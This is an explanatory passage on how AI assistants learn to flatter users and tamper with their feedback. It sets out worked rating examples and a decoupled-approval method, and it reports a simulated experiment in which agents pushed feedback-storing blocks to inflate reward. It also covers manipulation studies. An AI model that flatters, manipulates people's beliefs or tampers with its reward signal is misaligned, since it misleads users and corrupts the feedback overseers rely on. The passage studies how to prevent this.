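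Suppose an assistant can be honest or flattering. On a scale from 0 to 10, a person in a normal mood gives honesty a 5 and flattery a 4. Flattery also puts them in a good mood, which adds 3 points to any rating they give next.

| Assistant's action | Rating if asked about honesty | Rating if asked about flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 4 |
| Flattering | 8 | 7 |

An ordinary learner evaluates each action only by the feedback that immediately follows it. It receives a score of 5 after honesty and a score of 7 after flattery, so it learns to flatter.

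With decoupled approval, an assistant that flatters half the time sees an average of (5 + 8)/2 = 6.5 for honesty and (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 for flattery. The good mood raises both averages by 1.5, so the true difference of one point remains and the assistant learns to be honest. If it flatters in a share *q* of cases, the averages are 5 + 3*q* and 4 + 3*q*, so the difference is one point however often it flatters.

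Uesato and colleagues proved that the influence doesn't change the expected update if it adds the same amount to every rating. They recognise that this condition is often unrealistic. For example, flattery might make people more favourable towards flattery in particular. Suppose honesty averages 5 and flattery averages 4 + 3*q*, where *q* is the fraction of the time the assistant flatters. Flattery then averages higher once the assistant flatters more than a third of the time. An assistant that starts below that level learns to stop, and one that starts above it learns to flatter more. The researchers suggest that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough.

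The method was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. Movable blocks stored the agent's feedback, so the agent could raise its apparent reward by pushing them. The table shows how often agents tampered with the blocks and how much real reward they earned.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average real reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
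| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval of each action, which removed the agent's incentive to plan for chances to tamper. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. But a trained network supplied the approval, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge actions they have not seen carried out.

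Implicit feedback is hard to decouple because it arises only from what a person experiences. People can give a heart only to messages they have received, and the gaze and mouse movements that Chang and colleagues recorded exist only for answers that appeared on the screen. Showing the person the other answer does not help, because showing it is also an action by the system and can influence their reaction. Asking the person to imagine the other answer produces explicit feedback instead.

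A reward model like the one Han and colleagues built can score an answer that nobody has seen. But it learned from people's reactions to earlier messages, so its scores reflect whatever influence those messages had on them.

Another option is to ask annotators outside the conversation, as Nie and colleagues did. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it cannot exploit that person's weaknesses. It could still learn tricks that work on most annotators, and an annotator may not know what the user wants.

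### Influence that people want

Some influence is desirable. People go to teachers, doctors and friends partly to have their minds changed, and an assistant that never changed anyone's beliefs would be of little use. In *Towards Just-in-Time Adaptive Feedback* (2026), a language model commented on students' short essays about how to solve a problem, with the aim of changing their understanding. After revising their work in response to repeated comments, 32 of 35 students solved the quiz correctly, though that figure alone does not show how many would have succeeded without help.

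Judging an assistant only by what people wanted beforehand would rule out some good influence. For example, a student may dislike a difficult exercise and later be glad to have done it. Decoupled approval does not solve this problem, because it relies on the person's current judgment, which may be mistaken.

Sharma and colleagues ask whether people end up with accurate beliefs and act according to their own values. They do not treat changes in behaviour, or deference to an assistant, as harmful in themselves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured both how often models used manipulative tactics and whether participants' beliefs and behaviour changed, in experiments in the United States, the United Kingdom and India.

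Both approaches need evidence beyond the user's approval. For teaching, a quiz can show whether students learned, however they felt about the lesson. Such a test is much harder to find for relationship advice or companionship, where Han and colleagues saw some of the largest increases in hearts.
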